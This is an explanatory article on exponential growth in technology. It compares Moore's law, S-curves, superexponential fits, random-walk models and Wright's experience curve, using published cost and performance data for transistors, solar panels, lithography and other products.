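# Exponential growth in technology: what produces it, and whether different fields share it

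## What exponential growth in a technology means

A technology grows exponentially when some measure of it improves by about the same percentage every year. At 10% a year, a measure at 100 gains 10 in the next year and one at 200 gains 20, so the yearly gains get bigger while the percentage stays the same. The standard example is computer chips. For about half a century, manufacturers have doubled the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) on a chip roughly every two years. Researchers have since found fairly constant percentage rates of improvement in solar panels, plastics, milk and several dozen other products, most of which improve far more slowly than chips.

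Business and futurist writers also use "exponential technology" for a short list of fields, nearly always including computing and biotechnology, whose progress they expect to upend the economy. The mathematical definition of exponential growth is not limited to those fields, and it also covers candles if the best available estimate of their progress is right.

The idea goes back to Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel. The reference article *Moore's Law* describes the manufacturing trade-off he was looking at in 1965. Putting more transistors on one chip makes each transistor cheaper, but bigger chips also mean more losses from chips that do not work. The cost per transistor is lowest at some number in between, and Moore noticed that this number was roughly doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years, which lowers the increase over a decade from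 1,024-fold to 32-fold. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* recounts how other people then applied the idea to almost every performance metric of computer hardware.

### What is growing

People who call a technology exponential may be referring to any of six quantities. Performance is how well a device does its job, such as how accurately a clock runs. Cost is the money needed for one unit of that job, such as dollars per watt of solar capacity. Research effort is the people, money and equipment used to improve the technology. Adoption is the number of users, and economic impact covers revenues, productivity and jobs. The sixth quantity is the number of copies in existence.

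The same improvement can often be measured as better performance or lower cost. A manufacturer who halves the cost of a transistor can sell the old chip for less, or a better chip at the old price. In *Azeem Azhar* (Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, 2022), the transcript of a talk, the technology writer and investor Azeem Azhar remarks that buyers may not feel falling prices at all, since an iPhone has always cost them £600.

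The other four quantities can grow without any improvement in the technology, and Azhar uses several of them to argue for an "exponential age". In *Azeem Azhar*, a talk to software executives, he notes that products are taking fewer years to spread from 10% to 75% of American households. He also cites ByteDance's revenue, which rose from $7 billion to about $36 billion in two years, and the valuation of the software firm UiPath, which rose from $1 billion to $35 billion while he was finishing his book. His other example is the price of a transistor, which fell from $100 in 1958 to about a hundred-millionth of a dollar some sixty years later. Of these, only the transistor price, which halved every 1.8 years on average, measures how a technology improved.

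Household adoption cannot exceed 100%, and its speed depends heavily on what households already own. Azhar explains that television spread quickly because homes already had electricity. According to Counterpoint Research data reproduced by DLD News, smartphone sales grew exponentially and then levelled off when the market filled up. That levelling off does not mean phones stopped improving.

Research effort is probably the easiest measure to mistake for results. In the same talk, Azhar reports that the computation behind the most sophisticated machine-learning models rose 300,000-fold between 2013 and 2018. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows less than sixfold in five years, so nearly all of the rise must have come from other sources, including bigger budgets and more specialised chips. Computation is also an input to AI, so its growth doesn't measure how much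 the models improved.

Growth in the number of copies is also different from improvement in the thing being copied. Bacteria in a flask can double in number every half hour without any improvement in their biology, and a candle factory can double its output while making the same candle.

Even within one product, different quantities can improve at different rates. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, note that photovoltaic modules, the panels that turn sunlight into electricity, have become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980, while the other costs of a solar installation have lately fallen more slowly. Buyers of solar electricity therefore see less progress than buyers of panels. Farmer and Lafond study only unit cost because they have data on it and can compare it across technologies.

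### Domains and fields

A growth rate also has to apply to a clearly defined thing. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) use a unit called the technology domain, which is a set of artifacts that perform one function using one recognizable body of knowledge.

Both halves of the definition matter, because technologies that share only a purpose or only a body of knowledge can improve at different rates. Trains and aircraft both move people but rest on different knowledge. Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, found that every thirty years the speed of land transport multiplied by 1.86 between 1803 and 1965, and the speed of air transport by about 10 between 1884 and 1967. Transistors, laser diodes and photovoltaic cells share much of their underlying knowledge, the physics of semiconductors,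 but do different jobs. In the cost records that Farmer and Lafond collected, transistors got cheaper by about 39% a year, laser diodes by 30% and photovoltaics by 9.5%.

A field such as energy, medicine or synthetic biology contains many domains with different functions, so it has no single rate of change. Among the energy technologies in the same records, the cost of Danish wind turbines fell by about 4% a year, while the cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 14% a year. An average of the two rates would not describe either technology. Singh and colleagues mention software and clinical medicine as large fields in which hardly anyone has taken the measurements.

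The long-term rate for a domain describes how fast its best performance improves. Singh and colleagues define it by record-breaking performances across the whole domain, rather than by how individual products or companies do.

### The arithmetic

Singh and colleagues write improvement at a constant rate as

Q(t) = Q₀ exp(kt)

where Q is the performance metric, Q₀ its value at the start, t the number of years since then and k the rate of growth. Farmer and Lafond use the same formula for cost, p(t) = p₀ exp(µt), and call µ the drift. The drift is the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of the cost, and for an improving technology it is negative.

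Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln Q = ln Q₀ + kt, the equation of a straight line with slope k. This is why people often plot these records on a logarithmic axis, where the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A measure that declines exponentially also follows a straight line on such an axis, as Our World in Data explains.

An exponential curve has no point where growth suddenly takes off, though people often read one into it. On a logarithmic axis the curve is a straight line. On an ordinary axis it always seems to turn upward shortly before the right-hand edge, but extending the plot by ten years moves the bend ten years to the right. In podcast excerpts that the venture capital firm NFX published, Azhar says that exponential curves start slow and get very fast at some point, and he looks for the date of the "kink in the curve". He is asking about society, which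 may well have had such a kink, and he puts it between 2011 and 2015.

A metric with drift k changes by a factor of e^k each year, so the yearly change is e^k − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 divided by k, or about 0.69/k. A drift of −0.50 multiplies cost by 0.607 each year, which is a fall of 39% rather than 50%. For slow technologies, the drift is close to the yearly percentage change, so a drift of −0.10 gives a fall of 9.5%. The table converts some of Farmer and Lafond's drifts, with Moore's two-year doubling for comparison.

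| Series | Drift of cost | Yearly change in cost | Yearly change in output per dollar | Doubling time of output per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | −39% | +65% | 1.4 years |
| Two-year doubling | −0.35 | −29% | +41% | 2 years |
| Photovoltaics | −0.10 | −9.5% | +10.5% | 6.9 years |
| Milk (US) | −0.02 | −2.0% | +2.0% | 35 years |
| Nuclear electricity | +0.13 | +14% | −12% | none (cost doubles in 5.3 years) |

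Much of the confusion about Moore's law comes from switching between these columns. A two-year doubling is the same as a 41% yearly gain in transistors per dollar, a 29% yearly fall in cost per transistor, or a k of 0.35. Farmer and Lafond quote about 40%, and Azhar gives 41% in the NFX excerpts but 44 or 45% in his talk to software executives. Singh and colleagues put integrated chips at 36.5%, while MIT News gives 42% in its summary of their study. If the 36.5% is a value of k, it compounds to 44% a year, so some of these figures are closer than they look.

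The ambiguity is serious for very fast technologies. The fastest domain in the study by Singh and colleagues, software for managing computer networks, has an estimated improvement rate of 228.8%. Performance multiplies by 3.3 each year if that is an ordinary yearly percentage, but by nearly ten if it is a value of k, as in the paper's formula.

No real record is as smooth as the formula, so a "constant rate" in this literature means a constant average rate. Farmer and Lafond therefore treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's change is the drift plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. For photovoltaics, the typical shock is larger than the drift (a standard deviation of 0.15 against a drift of 0.10). Under this model, the price should rise in roughly one year out of four, even though the long-run trend is down.

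### Why the choice of scale matters

Percentages make sense only on a scale that has a true zero and on which equal ratios mean equal things. Twenty watts is twice ten watts, but 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because zero on the Celsius scale is just the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, so a temperature's yearly percentage growth would depend on the scale used. Switching from metres to feet doesn't change percentage growth, because it multiplies every value by the same number.

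But a true zero is not enough, because a rescaling that stretches one end of the scale more than the other can turn an exponential into some other curve. Taking logarithms, for example, turns it into a straight line. If the power of a sound doubles every year, its level rises by 3 decibels a year, because the decibel scale is logarithmic. An engineer who measures the sound's power would report exponential growth, while one who measures its level in decibels would report linear growth.

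Lienhard's history of refrigeration shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Between 1860 and 1933, the lowest temperature anyone could reach fell from 233 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) to 0.287. If we measure progress in degrees below room temperature, which Lienhard takes as 298 kelvin, the record rises from 65 degrees in 1860 to 216 in 1877, 278 in 1898, 294 in 1908 and 297.7 in 1933. That curve rises steeply and then flattens, and an observer using this measure in 1908 would have thought the work nearly finished.

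Lienhard instead used the inverse of absolute temperature, minus its value at room temperature. On that scale, the same laboratory records lie close to an exponential that multiplies by 21.5 every thirty years, and the apparently flat stretch from 1908 to 1933 is a fifteenfold gain. He had decent reasons for his choice, because the inverse is more fundamental in thermodynamics and rises without limit as the temperature approaches absolute zero. Still, refrigeration fits an exponential only on this scale, not on the other. His result for mechanical clocks similarly depends on his decision to score a clock by how many days it runs before it is one second off.

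Crop yields raise a different problem, because everyone accepts the scale used to measure them. A yield that starts at 100 and gains 1.5 every year grows by 1.5% in the first year but by only 1.0% a year once it reaches 150. An OECD essay on research productivity describes a disagreement over this pattern. Some economists take it as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, since constant research effort produces a shrinking percentage gain. Others reply that constant effort still produces the same absolute gain. Both calculations are correct, and the yields alone cannot show whether a fixed amount of research should be expected to produce a constant percentage gain or a constant absolute one.

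The unit may also change over the years. Farmer and Lafond regard electricity as a favourable case because a kilowatt-hour is the same in any year, but cleaner and safer generation costs money, and that has pushed up the historical prices of coal and nuclear power. Television sets are an unfavourable case because their quality has risen so much that the price per set is for a different product each decade. Farmer and Lafond admit that they would have little data left if they dropped every questionable series.

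### What counts as an exponential technology

Definitions of an exponential technology differ mainly in how fast the technology must improve. The loosest definition requires only that it improve at a constant yearly percentage rate, whether fast or slow. Singh and colleagues hold that all technological domains improve this way, each at its own rate, and call this pattern the generalized Moore's law.

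Lienhard took thirty years as the productive span of an engineer or inventor and asked by what factor, n, the quality of a technology multiplies in that time. Quality after t years is then Q = Q₀n^(t/30), so k = ln n / 30. He guessed that the pace has a social cause, since within a generation people neither demand nor absorb more improvement than they have come to expect from a device. In his fourteen examples, n stayed constant until a different kind of device replaced the technology or until the technology was "complete", meaning that further inventions could no longer improve it indefinitely.

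He limited this to metrics that engineers were really trying to improve and that were constrained only by human ingenuity and the state of supporting technology. Size for its own sake does not count, which rules out tall buildings and big turbines.

In the NFX excerpts, Azhar defines an exponential technology as one that improves in price-performance "by more than 10% per year, for many decades". He contrasts this with the diesel engine and electricity at the turn of the twentieth century, which he says improved at 1% to 3% a year and only for a few years. The claim that improvement lasted only a few years looks doubtful, at least for older technologies. According to Lienhard, steam engines gained about 3% a year in efficiency for over a century.

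The popular version is looser. In an interview in Reichental's *Exponential technologies*, Peter Diamandis, a co-founder of Singularity University, says that "technology is doubling in power" and that ten doublings make a thing 10,000 times better. The correct figure is 1,024, though his figure of a million for twenty doublings is right. Fiveable, a publisher of study guides, gives the textbook definition, in which exponential technologies double in power or speed while their cost falls exponentially.

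This formula leaves out the doubling time, and anything that improves at a constant rate eventually doubles. It also makes it easy to count one gain twice. If manufacturers double the transistors on a chip in two years and charge the same for the chip, the price per transistor halves, but that is the same gain stated another way. If the price of the whole chip also halves, transistors per dollar have quadrupled rather than doubled.

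The table applies the four definitions to four technologies.

| Technology | Constant yearly rate | Lienhard's n | At least 10% a year for decades | Doubling performance, falling cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candles (estimated 2.8% a year) | yes | about 2.3 | no | performance doubles in about 25 years |
| Coal (price of the fuel) | no trend | about 1 | no | no |
| Nuclear electricity (cost up 14% a year) | yes, in the wrong direction | below 1 | no | no |
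| Transistors (cost down 39% a year) | yes | about 3 million | yes | output per dollar doubles in about 17 months |

Singh and colleagues estimated the candle figure from the position of 124 patents in the network of patent citations, not from measurements of candles. If the estimate is accurate, candles improve faster than the mechanical clock (n of 1.95) and land transport (1.86), both of which Lienhard counted as good exponentials. Speed seems to be the only possible reason not to count the candle as one too.

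Whether coal counts as an exponentially improving technology depends on whether one means the fuel, the power stations or the steam engines. The price of the fuel has not fallen exponentially. It has risen and fallen by a factor of about three over 150 years, and Farmer and Lafond find that, after inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890. Lienhard would probably have excluded this price, because it depends on geology as well as ingenuity. But Farmer and Lafond also note that coal-fired power stations became considerably cheaper to build over the twentieth century, and in Lienhard's data the efficiency of coal-burning steam engines multiplied by 2.5 every thirty years from 1742 until about 1850.

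The cost of nuclear electricity went up, but how fast is less clear. With twenty years of data, a drift of +0.13 implies that the cost rose almost twelvefold from the first year to the last. Farmer and Lafond describe a two- or threefold increase elsewhere in the same paper, so the 14% annual rate is best treated as rough.

Transistors pass every test, but their value of n varies widely with the data used. A two-year doubling multiplies performance by about 33,000 in thirty years. The drift of −0.50 in the cost data gives 3.3 million. Lienhard got two billion using the number of components per circuit from 1959 to 1976, when it was doubling about once a year. These figures for the same industry differ so much because thirty years of compounding turns modest differences in the yearly rate into large differences in the total.

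Azhar's threshold excludes candles, but it can be awkward to apply to technologies close to it. The drift of −0.10 for photovoltaics can be described as a 9.5% yearly fall in cost or a 10.5% yearly gain in watts per dollar, so solar power, one of his main examples, qualifies only on the second measure. He also counts wind turbines, but the Danish series, at about 4% a year, would not qualify. Other countries and later years may look better. Nobody can apply the requirement of "many decades" to a young technology, so Azhar is making a forecast when he includes the cost of reprogramming cells based on five or six years of 50% declines.

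Without the threshold, nearly every technology that improves at all counts as exponential. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, set aside 13 whose costs were not clearly falling, and fitted the same exponential model to the remaining 53. One of these is milk, whose price fell by only 2% a year, but so steadily that the statistical evidence of a decline is stronger for milk than for hard disks. Rates of improvement vary even more among the 1,757 domains of Singh and colleagues. The slowest domain, mechanical devices for removing hair and wrinkles, takes more than 36 years to double its performance, and the fastest takes at most seven months.

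## Telling exponential growth from S-curves and faster growth

A technology that improves exponentially gains a constant percentage each year. If that percentage falls as the technology approaches a ceiling, growth follows an S-curve. Growth is superexponential if the percentage rises over time. Both can look exponential for years, and a forecaster who picks the wrong shape can be off by a factor of ten within a decade.

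### The logistic curve

The usual S-curve is the logistic curve. If y is the performance metric, L its ceiling and r its growth rate when it is far below the ceiling, then at any moment y grows at the rate

r(1 − y/L)

The bracket is the share of the ceiling that the technology has not yet used. The growth rate is 99% of r when the technology is at 1% of the ceiling, and still 90% of r at 10%. It falls to half of r at 50% of the ceiling and to a tenth of r at 90%.

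If a metric stands at 10, with a ceiling of 100 and an r of 0.5 per year, an exponential forecast multiplies it by e⁵, or about 148, over ten years, to 1,484. The logistic curve can rise at most tenfold because of the ceiling, and it reaches 94 in that time, so the exponential forecast is too high by a factor of almost 16.

The forecaster could hardly have predicted the slowdown from the earlier data. If the record began at 1, the logistic curve takes 4.8 years to reach 10, by which time an exponential with the same r would have reached 11. Photovoltaic prices typically deviate from their trend by more than this 10% difference in a single year. With a ceiling of 1,000 instead of 100, the growth rate at 10 would have been 0.495 instead of 0.45. The data therefore contain almost no information about the ceiling, although it determines most of what happens in the next decade. The slowdown becomes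 obvious around the halfway point, about four years later, when the metric can double only once more.

One response is to forecast without a ceiling. A commenter discussing the LessWrong post *all exponentials are eventually s curves* argues that an exponential is a perfectly good local model, and that adding a ceiling without a basis for placing it tends to make a forecast worse. That seems right for short forecasts. For longer ones, knowing the ceiling in advance would help a great deal, and some innovation scholars thought it could be worked out from physics.

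### The dispute over S-curves

In the 1970s and 1980s, many of these scholars thought it normal for a technology's progress to flatten. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) describes their life-cycle theory, in which a technology goes through an uncertain early period, manufacturers settle on a dominant design, and progress then speeds up until the design is exhausted and further investment brings little improvement. Foster argued in 1986 that physical law sets the limit. Sails, for instance, can turn only so much of the wind's power into motion, however much designers refine the ship. Sahal thought that designers mostly improve a product by changing its size or adding complexity, and that either eventually makes the design unworkable.

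Henderson checked this against optical lithography, in which chip makers print circuits on silicon by shining light through a patterned mask. The main measure of progress is the smallest feature that a machine can print, and a formula from optics called the Rayleigh criterion gives its size:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k₁ is a constant that depends on the lens, the light-sensitive coating and other factors. In the late 1970s, industry experts thought that wavelengths of light below about 0.24 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) would be hard to use. They also took 0.167 as the largest practical aperture and 1 as the value of k₁. Those values gave a limit of 1.44 microns for optical lithography.

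They had a decent reason for the limit on lenses. A larger lens produces a finer image but keeps it sharp over a shorter distance. This distance, called the depth of focus, shrinks with the square of the aperture. Chip makers at the time wanted a depth of focus three times the feature size, which no lens with an aperture above about 0.17 could provide.

The formula was right, but most of the values the experts put into it turned out to be wrong. Nikon and Canon entered the industry with much better lenses, chip makers learned to work with a shallower depth of focus, and better coatings and process control lowered k₁.

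| Quantity | Experts' assumption, late 1970s | Practice by the early 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Largest usable numerical aperture | 0.167 | about 0.50 |
| Depth of focus that chip makers need | 3 times the feature size | about equal to the feature size |
| k₁ | 1.0 | 0.8 in production, 0.5 in research |
| Smallest feature with 0.24-micron light | 1.44 microns | 0.38 microns in production, 0.24 in research |

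The last row applies the formula to the numbers above it. By the time Henderson wrote, experts had revised the estimated limit to about 0.2 microns and expected a replacement within three to four years. IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on one candidate, X-ray lithography. Pease later reported that X-rays and electron beams had still not displaced deep-ultraviolet lithography, even though both could print finer features. Electron beams had drawn lines narrower than 0.1 microns as early as 1960.

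Henderson points out that if X-ray machines had arrived on schedule, historians could have drawn a neat S-curve for optical lithography and explained it with the Rayleigh criterion. She also cites Christensen's research on disk drives, in which firms that expected a component to reach its limit moved their money to competing technologies and so made the prediction come true. Singh and colleagues note that the flattening of individual components in Christensen's data was specific to particular firms. They conclude that S-curves are short stretches of a noisy exponential and do not hold up over the long term.

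That goes further than Henderson's evidence. She says that early rapid advances in lithography had given way to much slower progress, and that at first glance her graphs look strikingly like the classic life cycle. Her case shows that experts could not calculate the ceiling, but not that progress continued at a constant percentage rate. One industry would also be weak support for a general rule.

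Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scholars who follow one design or firm often see flattening, because competitors overtake firms and new designs replace old ones. The records that Singh and colleagues use cover a whole domain, so a new lens from Nikon continues the lithography curve even if an American rival's curve has flattened.

### How S-curves can add up to an exponential

Performance can grow exponentially for a long time even if every individual technology flattens out. Suppose each generation of a device has ten times the performance ceiling of the last and replaces it after eight years. Each generation follows its own S-curve, while the best available performance rises tenfold every eight years, or 33% a year on average. The growth stays exponential only if the ceilings rise by a constant factor and the replacements come at regular intervals. If the intervals kept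 getting longer, growth would be slower than exponential, and if they kept getting shorter, it would be faster.

*Exponential Laws of Computing Growth* (Denning and Lewis, 2017) explains the history of computing in this way and calls the switches "technology jumping". For example, clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs per second, rose from about 5 million in 1981 to 2 billion in 2000, then levelled off at around 3.5 billion because faster chips produced more heat than manufacturers could affordably remove. Manufacturers switched to putting several processors, or cores, on each chip.

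Whether that switch continued the old curve depends on the program. If a tenth of a program's work has to run step by step, no number of cores can make it run more than ten times as fast, so its speed levels off as cores are added. A job like serving email to millions of people splits into many independent pieces, so doubling the cores roughly doubles the output, and companies running such jobs saw growth continue.

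Denning and Lewis add that growth has to happen at three levels together: the chip, the whole computer and the community of users. A faster chip is not much use if the computer's memory cannot keep up. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, so manufacturers cannot pay for the next one unless their market grows too.

As evidence, they report that the fastest computers became about a trillion times faster between 1965 and 2015, doubling roughly every 1.3 years. They also cite a graph by the futurist Ray Kurzweil showing a 100-trillion-fold increase across five kinds of computing technology between 1900 and 2000. They give the same doubling time for this graph, but an increase that large in a century means doubling about every 2.15 years.

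Their mathematics also proves less than they want. They derive an S-curve for the number of people who adopt a technology, assuming that each user persuades others at a constant rate, but performance need not follow the same curve. They do not derive the regular supply of replacements that a long exponential requires, so their expectation of many more years of exponential growth depends mainly on the past record and on engineers' optimism about new kinds of chips. They suggest that this kind of growth may be unique to computing, which is hard to reconcile with the dozens of slower exponentials that Farmer and Lafond collected.

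### Growth faster than exponential

Even computing may not fit an exponential over long enough periods. The economist William Nordhaus concluded in 2007, from his own measures of processing speed, that the trend had a major break around the Second World War. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Béla Nagy and three co-authors tested whether growth was exponential on six measures. Three were how much information a device can store in a given volume, how much a cable can carry per second, and how many calculations a machine can do per second. The other three were versions of these that account for cost. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. Other researchers had already fitted exponentials to the same data.

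Nagy and his co-authors kept only the record-breaking points and fitted a curve with an adjustable shape:

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here t is time, α and β set the level and pace, and λ sets the shape. A λ of 1 gives a straight line, and the curve approaches an exponential as λ approaches 0. A negative λ gives superexponential growth, in which the doubling time shrinks by the same amount each year. The estimated λ was negative in all six cases, by a statistically significant amount.

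Taken literally, this curve reaches infinite performance on a particular date, when its doubling time falls to zero. Infinite performance is physically impossible, so the curve must fail before then. The estimated dates are also far too uncertain to use.

Other curves fit about as well. The researchers tried two exponentials joined at a break, and a "double exponential", proposed by Kurzweil, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. They compared the fits with a score that rewards closeness to the data and penalises extra parameters. The two joined exponentials scored best on five of the six measures, but the margins were too small to show which curve is right. All the curves run close together through the historical data and then diverge widely. After a single break, the present growth rate could continue, whereas on the other two curves it keeps rising.

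The upward bend could also come from combining different technologies. The series for calculation runs from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, and Singh and colleagues would probably count these as several domains. Even if each technology improved at a constant rate, the combined series would grow superexponentially, bending upwards on a logarithmic axis wherever a faster-improving technology overtook a slower one.

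This would reconcile the result with the generalized Moore's law, which concerns single domains. Farmer and Lafond suggest a simpler compromise, that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over about fifty years or less. In either case, a forecaster with thirty years of data on one technology can't infer much from a bend that shows up over a century and several technologies.

### Fixed trends and random walks

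How much a bend proves also depends on how the noise behaves. Farmer and Lafond compare their random walk with a fixed trend, where y is the logarithm of a technology's cost:

- Fixed trend: yₜ = y₀ + µt + eₜ
- Random walk with drift: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + µ + nₜ

In both, µ is the drift, and e and n are random shocks. With a fixed trend, a shock affects one year and the cost then returns to the line. In a random walk, shocks accumulate, so forecasts become less certain the further ahead they reach.

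Suppose the price of a solar panel usually falls by 9.5% a year and the trend puts it at $100 this year, but a shortage pushes it up to $130. The fixed trend predicts about $90 for next year. The random walk predicts about $118, because it treats the increase as permanent and applies the usual percentage fall to the new price.

If costs follow a random walk, chance alone can make steady exponential improvement appear to slow down or speed up. If a technology has the drift and typical shock of photovoltaics (−0.10 and 0.15) and twenty years of its data are split in half, the average rates of the two decades will typically differ by about 0.07, even though the underlying rate never changes. An improvement of 0.13 a year in the first decade and 0.07 in the second would look like the top of an S-curve, while the reverse order would look like superexponential growth.

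Most of Farmer and Lafond's series have only 15 or 20 points, too few even for the standard tests of whether shocks accumulate. So they compared how well a random walk and a fixed trend forecast later costs, pooling the results from many technologies. On average the random walk did better, especially over short periods. Some of the underlying trends changed, but not by enough or often enough to make forecasting useless. This is good evidence for using a random walk with a constant drift as a default, but a slight curve in any one technology could easily go unnoticed in such short series.

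Nagy and his co-authors had much longer series, and they allowed for shocks that persist for some years before fading. That makes their rejection of the exponential more convincing than one based on an ordinary regression, which usually treats each year's deviation as independent of the last. But if shocks never fade, a bend could more easily arise by chance.

### Sudden advances

Progress may also come in jumps, with long stretches of little change between them. Sood and Tellis reported in 2005 that the 14 technologies they studied improved in steps rather than along a single S-curve. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) looked for this pattern in about 1.74 million records of electronic components from the catalogues of the distributors DigiKey and Mouser.

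The study tracked individual specifications, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each year it took the 99th percentile of new products, or the 1st percentile where lower is better, and defined the frontier as the best of these values so far. A year counted as a substantial advance if the frontier had improved by more than about 26% since the last year with enough data.

A hand-picked set of 29 specifications contained 63 episodes of substantial advance, and 49 of these (78%) lasted a single year. The share stayed between 72% and 83% when the threshold for a substantial advance was set anywhere from 12% to a doubling. In 73 three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year supplied an average of 79% of the total gain, measured in logarithms, compared with 33% under perfectly even growth.

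This evidence against smooth exponential growth is weaker than it looks, because M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that they did not compare it with a model of smooth progress. Their frontier moves in steps by construction, and a gap in the data can make several years of improvement look like one jump. Choosing periods that begin with a big gain also guarantees that the first year will look important.

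A noisy exponential can produce the first result. If a specification improves as a random walk with the photovoltaic numbers, it will gain more than 26% in about 19% of years. After one such gain, the chance of another the next year is also 19%, so about 81% of episodes will last only one year, slightly more than in the real data. The second result is harder to reproduce. In the same random walk, the first year would supply roughly 60% of the three-year gain rather than 79%, though a slower trend would narrow the difference.

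M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to predict the jumps, using 204 specifications and test years from 2005 to 2023. They compared a model that used only the history of the frontier with one that added twenty indicators from the catalogues, including competition between manufacturers and changes in the range of products on sale. The extra indicators made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 test years. When the larger model's forecast chance of an advance was between 20% and 30%, an advance followed only 11% of the time. The catalogues have no data on prices paid or quantities sold, so better indicators may still exist.

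Even if the jumps are real, growth over decades can still be exponential. A component that improves by 26% once every five years gains an average of 4.7% a year, and after thirty years its record would be hard to tell from steady growth at that rate. The difference matters much more to an engineer planning next year's product, who would see no improvement in four years out of five.

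## Growth driven by rising production and research effort

One explanation for exponential improvement in technology is growth in production and research effort. Manufacturers of a successful product usually make more of it each year, and companies and governments spend more on research. If production and research spending grow exponentially, performance could too, even if time itself had no effect. Improvement would then slow when they stopped growing.

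### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building a given aircraft model in a given plant falls by a fixed percentage every time the total number built doubles. He went on to run American aircraft production during the Second World War and, according to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, reputedly used his own law to forecast costs. Researchers now apply Wright's law to whole industries as well as single plants, and often call it the experience curve or learning curve. In symbols it is

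c = c₀Z^(−b)

where c is the cost of one unit, Z is cumulative production (everything made so far), c₀ is the cost of the first unit and b measures how quickly cost responds. Each doubling of Z multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so a b of 0.32 means a 20% fall per doubling.

The usual explanation is learning by doing, in which workers and managers find better methods on the job. An armoured car that Ford built during the Second World War fits this explanation well. Production peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but labour hours per car kept falling. Economies of scale can't easily explain that, since Ford was making fewer cars.

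Cumulative production tends to rise along with investment in machinery and research, so an experience curve can include much more than learning on the job. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, studied more than 4,400 rocket launches between 1960 and 2025 and found that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell by about 21% with each doubling of the cumulative payload. Within a single family of rockets, the cost fell by only about 6% per doubling. Before 1995, the average fell entirely because customers switched to cheaper rockets, while costs within families rose.

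### How rising production can produce an exponential

Wright's law says nothing about time. In 1979 Devendra Sahal showed what it implies when production grows exponentially. Suppose that cumulative production grows at a rate r:

Z(t) = Z₀ exp(rt)

Putting this into Wright's law gives

c(t) = c₀Z₀^(−b) exp(−brt)

which is an exponential fall in cost with a drift of −br. An observer who plotted only cost against time would see a generalized Moore's law, even though production was doing all the work.

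A product's cost might fall by 20% each time cumulative production doubles. If annual production has long grown by 30% a year, cumulative production also grows by 30% a year, because each year's output is 30% of everything made before. Cost is then multiplied by 1.3^(−0.32) each year, a fall of about 8%. If production grows by 5% a year instead, the long-run fall is only about 1.6% a year.

The change from one rate to the other would be gradual. When production growth drops from 30% to 5% a year, a year's output is still large compared with the accumulated total, so the total keeps growing faster than 5% a year for decades. Ten years after the slowdown, cost would still be falling by about 3% a year.

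*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports separate measurements of b, r and the drift of cost for 51 products. For five of them, the table compares the measured drift with the drift given by Sahal's formula. The paper's series for photovoltaics differs from the one that gave the drift of −0.10 used earlier.

| Product | Growth rate of cumulative production (r) | Cost fall per doubling | Drift from Sahal's formula | Measured drift |
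|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.58 | 44% | −0.49 | −0.50 |
| Photovoltaics | 0.32 | 23% | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Wind turbines | 0.36 | 5% | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Beer | 0.15 | 15% | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Milk | 0.007 | 83% | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The formula works well, but that doesn't show that production causes the improvement, because some value of b will make the formula fit whenever production and cost both follow smooth exponentials.

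At its measured growth rate, cumulative milk production takes about a century to double, so experience could explain the 2% yearly fall in milk's cost only if each doubling cut the cost by 83%. Dairy farming seems more likely to have improved for other reasons. The 83% figure also results partly from how the researchers estimated milk production before records began.

Cumulative production of wind turbines and photovoltaics grew at similar rates, but photovoltaics got cheaper about three times as fast. Rising production cannot explain that difference unless something else explains why doubling cumulative production reduces the cost of photovoltaics so much more than that of wind turbines.

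### Forecasting tests

If production drives improvement, forecasts that use production should beat those that use only time. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested this on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. It made hindcasts with six formulas, including Wright's law, the generalized Moore's law and a formula based on annual rather than cumulative production.

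Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, but only by a small margin. Errors from Moore's law grew slightly faster than those from Wright's law as forecasts reached further ahead, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. A formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

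Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison with 51 technologies, most of them from the same database. They estimated each trend from six years of data and forecast up to twenty years ahead. Again Wright's law was only slightly better, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. For photovoltaics, Wright's law left a typical yearly change in cost of 0.145 unexplained, and Moore's law left 0.153. Wright's law had a similarly small advantage for transistors (0.226 against 0.240), but Moore's law was better for hard disks (0.314 against 0.364 for Wright's).

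These results are less favourable to Wright's law than they look, because its forecasts used the actual production of later years, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. However, a 2008 comparison by Stephan Alberth found Wright's law vastly superior, so not every comparison finds a near-tie.

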